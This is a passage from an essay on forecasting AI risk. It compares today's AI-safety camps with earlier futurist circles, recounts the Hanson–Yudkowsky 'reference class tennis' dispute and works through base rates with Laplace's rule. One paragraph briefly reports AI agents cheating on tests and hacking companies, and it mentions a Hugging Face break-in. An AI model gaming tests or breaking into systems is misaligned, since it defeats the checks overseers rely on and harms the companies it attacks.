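| Google's AI staff, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4% |

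The staff figures probably include many people who don't build models, and Mowshowitz notes that far more than 4 per cent of the best-known names signed. Some people who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter, and others may never have seen it. The signatures are not fully independent of the older circles, since some people joined these companies because they had read Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Anthropic, which has especially close ties to those circles, also has the highest share of signers.

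Other people seem to have become concerned in a different way. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), lawmakers responded to reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies, and warned of models "going rogue". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a leading proponent of faster development, but after the Hugging Face break-in he said that the world might have to pace AI so that society has time to adapt. In a memo described in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown if necessary.

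Foresight had nothing like this. Chemists and physicists who looked at assemblers from outside mostly thought the danger imaginary.

### The outside view and "reference class tennis"

The dispute over how to use such precedents grew partly out of the Extropians' mailing list. Psychologists distinguish between an inside view, which starts from the details of a plan, and an outside view, which starts from how similar plans turned out. Daniel Kahneman, who helped introduce the distinction, once worked on a school curriculum that his team expected to finish in about two years. It took eight, roughly as long as similar teams had needed.

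In October 2005 Hanson proposed an outside view of AI on the list. He suggested collecting every case in which someone had predicted an event and said that it was unlike anything before. The share of those events that happened, and how long they took, would give a rough estimate for the next one. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) objected that Hanson had chosen this class already having a good idea of what it would show. He asked why Hanson didn't use all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in N. He argued that AI, unlike the curriculum, had no obvious reference class, and concluded that anyone who put a date on AI's arrival was "just... plain... screwed". This was a sensible view, but he had not held it four years earlier.

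Hanson (2008), in *Outside View of Singularity*, tried a class with numbers in it. He counted four past jumps in the rate of growth.

| Growth mode | Began | What doubled | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | About 600 million years ago | Brain size | 34 million years |
| Human hunters | About 2 million years ago | Population | 230,000 years |
| Farming | Several thousand years ago | Population | 860 years |
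| Industry | About 1730 | The economy | 58 years at first, later 15 |

Each mode grew about 57 to 267 times as fast as the one before. If the next jump is similar, the economy's doubling time will fall from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's own method gave a week to a month. He thought another jump was perhaps already overdue. He also thought an AI in a basement was unlikely to take over the world, because pioneers had gained less of an advantage with each transition. He warned readers to expect excuses about why the next transition would be an exception.

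About two years later, a LessWrong member called taw used an outside view to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that belief in the singularity belonged with all other beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had ever come true. Readers replied that the Industrial Revolution had produced something very like a new world.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, called this contest "reference class tennis" and offered a reference class of his own, grouping self-improving AI with the origin of life and the point at which human design began to replace evolution. By that comparison, people who expect things to go on much as before end up looking "pathetically overconservative". Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that it resembled the examples they preferred.

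Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works for homework. Japanese students who expected to finish an essay ten days early usually finished one day early, and when asked about previous essays, they said they had finished those one day early too. A forecaster should ignore a student's explanation of why this time will be different, because there are many past essays and they resemble the new one as closely as they resemble one another. Self-improving software does not resemble farming as closely as one student essay resembles another.

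Hanson answered in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion, and had spent far more time than most people arguing about AI in detail. He saw inside and outside views as ends of a scale and thought the real issue was whose abstractions had better evidence. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson didn't usually try to end discussions but thought the 2008 post had done so, by treating further argument as a wish to show off. Both had a point. Anyone can avoid an unwelcome base rate by claiming their case is special, but some cases are special, and only an argument about details can show which. A comment under *Outside View as the Main Debiasing Technique* says more generally that people need an inside view to decide which class something belongs to.

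By 2021 people were using the term "outside view" for so many things that Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, wanted them to stop using it. His *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) listed at least eight of these uses, including extending a trend, deferring to experts and distrusting whatever sounds weird. He guessed that only a fifth of uses involved a reference class, and argued that the evidence for real reference classes was giving the other methods undeserved authority. He described an analogy as a reference class "with lower standards", meaning fewer cases and looser similarities. A critical reviewer thought that a permanent ban went too far and that asking people what they mean would be enough.

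The comparison between the futurist circles and today's camps is an analogy rather than a reference class by Kokotajlo's standard, because four overlapping groups are too few, and too unlike one another, to supply a base rate. Entrants in forecasting tournaments also have to choose among many possible reference classes, and the best of them still do well, which offers some reassurance about "reference class tennis". But they get regular results to learn from, which nobody forecasting superintelligence does.

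The claim that AI has made old base rates useless needs equal care. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class*, a LessWrong essay from August 2025, argues that past rates of individual achievement no longer apply when a model can write a paper or start a business in an afternoon. This may be right about papers, but Hanson's favourite example of the same reasoning was the belief, during the late-1990s technology boom, that the old rules did not apply to internet companies.

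### What four failures are worth

Treating the analogy as a base rate for a moment shows how fragile the result would be. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success in the next case from s successes in n earlier ones:

chance of success = (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession assumes that before seeing any cases, every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. The L5 Society's space colonies, Foresight's assemblers, the Extropians' conquest of ageing and the singularitarians' superhuman AI had all failed to arrive by 2020, the last year in the range Yudkowsky gave in 2001. If these are four independent cases, then under the rule the chance that today's forecasts of superhuman AI come true is (0 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or 1 in 6.

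They were not independent. Drexler belonged to three of the circles, and the same habits of reasoning ran through all four. If shared membership makes them really a single case, the chance is (0 + 1) ÷ (1 + 2), or 1 in 3. A common statistical shortcut handles the ground in between. If the cases have a correlation of r, they carry as much information as

4 ÷ (1 + 3r)

independent ones. With r at 0.5 that is 1.6 cases, and Laplace's rule gives about 28 per cent. So the more a critic stresses that these were all the same people, the less the four failures prove.

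Changing what counts as success moves the answer at least as far.

| What counts as success | Successes | Cases | Chance for the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technology arrived by 2020 | 0 | 4 | 17% |
| The same, with the circles as one case | 0 | 1 | 33% |
| The group backed a technology that had become important by 2026 | 1 (AI) | 4 | 33% |
| The same, crediting the Extropians with digital cash | 2 | 4 | 50% |
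| The feared disaster happened once the technology existed | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The last figure is only the rule's starting point. Nobody built an assembler, so there are no cases to show whether assemblers would have gone out of control. Even odds are also a very high starting probability for a prediction that the world is about to change completely. Jeffreys' prior, another standard starting assumption, gives 1 in 10 after four independent failures and 1 in 4 after one.

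Another difficulty is that people remember these communities partly because their predictions failed. An author who keeps looking for futurists who were wrong until there are four examples will find four whether the true success rate is 5 per cent or 60, so the count can't be used to estimate the rate. A fairer list would cover all small groups that campaigned for a technology nobody could yet build, but no one has compiled it. It would include the German rocket enthusiasts of the late 1920s, the physicists around Leo Szilard, who thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and Douglas Engelbart's computer laboratory. Adding those three successes to the four failures gives an estimated success rate of (3 + 1) ÷ (7 + 2), or 44 per cent, by Laplace's rule of succession. This estimate is no better, because the three successes were also chosen from groups that became famous.

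### Dates, dangers and habits of reasoning

The precedent is most useful for judging dates. The older circles usually expected advances too early, but their forecasts were better for software than for medicine or manufacturing. AI development is mostly software, but many promises about what AI will do next also depend on progress in those slower fields. A forecast that superhuman AI will arrive by 2030 is partly about software, and people can check it against the progress of existing systems, whereas a forecast that it will abolish ageing by 2035 also depends on laboratories and clinical trials.

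History can also show that an argument has been used before. A few years before Kokotajlo's essay, some forecasters reasoned that AI had reached insect-level intelligence just as computers reached the power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive once computers matched the human brain. Hans Moravec had already made the claim about insects in 1988, and ten years later Bostrom dated the same milestone to the 1970s. Careful people have placed insect-level intelligence in three different decades, so it is a poor marker of progress.

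For judging whether a danger is real, the old failures offer very little. The risk from a technology has two parts:

chance of disaster = P(it arrives) × P(disaster, if it arrives)

Suppose someone in 1990 gave assemblers a 30 per cent chance of arriving by 2020 and thought they would then have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, for a total risk of 3 per cent. By 2020 that person should have concluded that the 30 per cent was probably too high, but kept the 10 per cent unchanged. Much of the argument about AI now concerns how AI systems would behave, and evidence from tests and from incidents like the Hugging Face break-in is far more useful for that question than the history of nanotechnology.

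Precedent is more helpful for judging how a group reasons, because that depends on people, who have changed less than technology has. Garfinkel thought that "Death with Dignity" contained few new arguments, so he attributed the stir it caused partly to readers' deference to its author, Yudkowsky. A newcomer to the discussion, who had blamed "reverence and fealty" for the lack of disagreement, agreed. Yudkowsky had published hundreds of thousands of words of argument in the preceding months and years, which another commenter said gave readers more than his reputation to judge by, but few people had read them.

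The same thread has a small example of how agreement can look stronger than it is. One participant cited Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, as a second expert who had entered the field later and reached nearly the same estimate of doom as Yudkowsky. Another replied that someone who disagreed was unlikely to have become director. Soares could still be right, and he may well have reached his view on his own before he was hired. But a critic counting independent opinions, like one counting failed communities, first has to find out who influenced whom.
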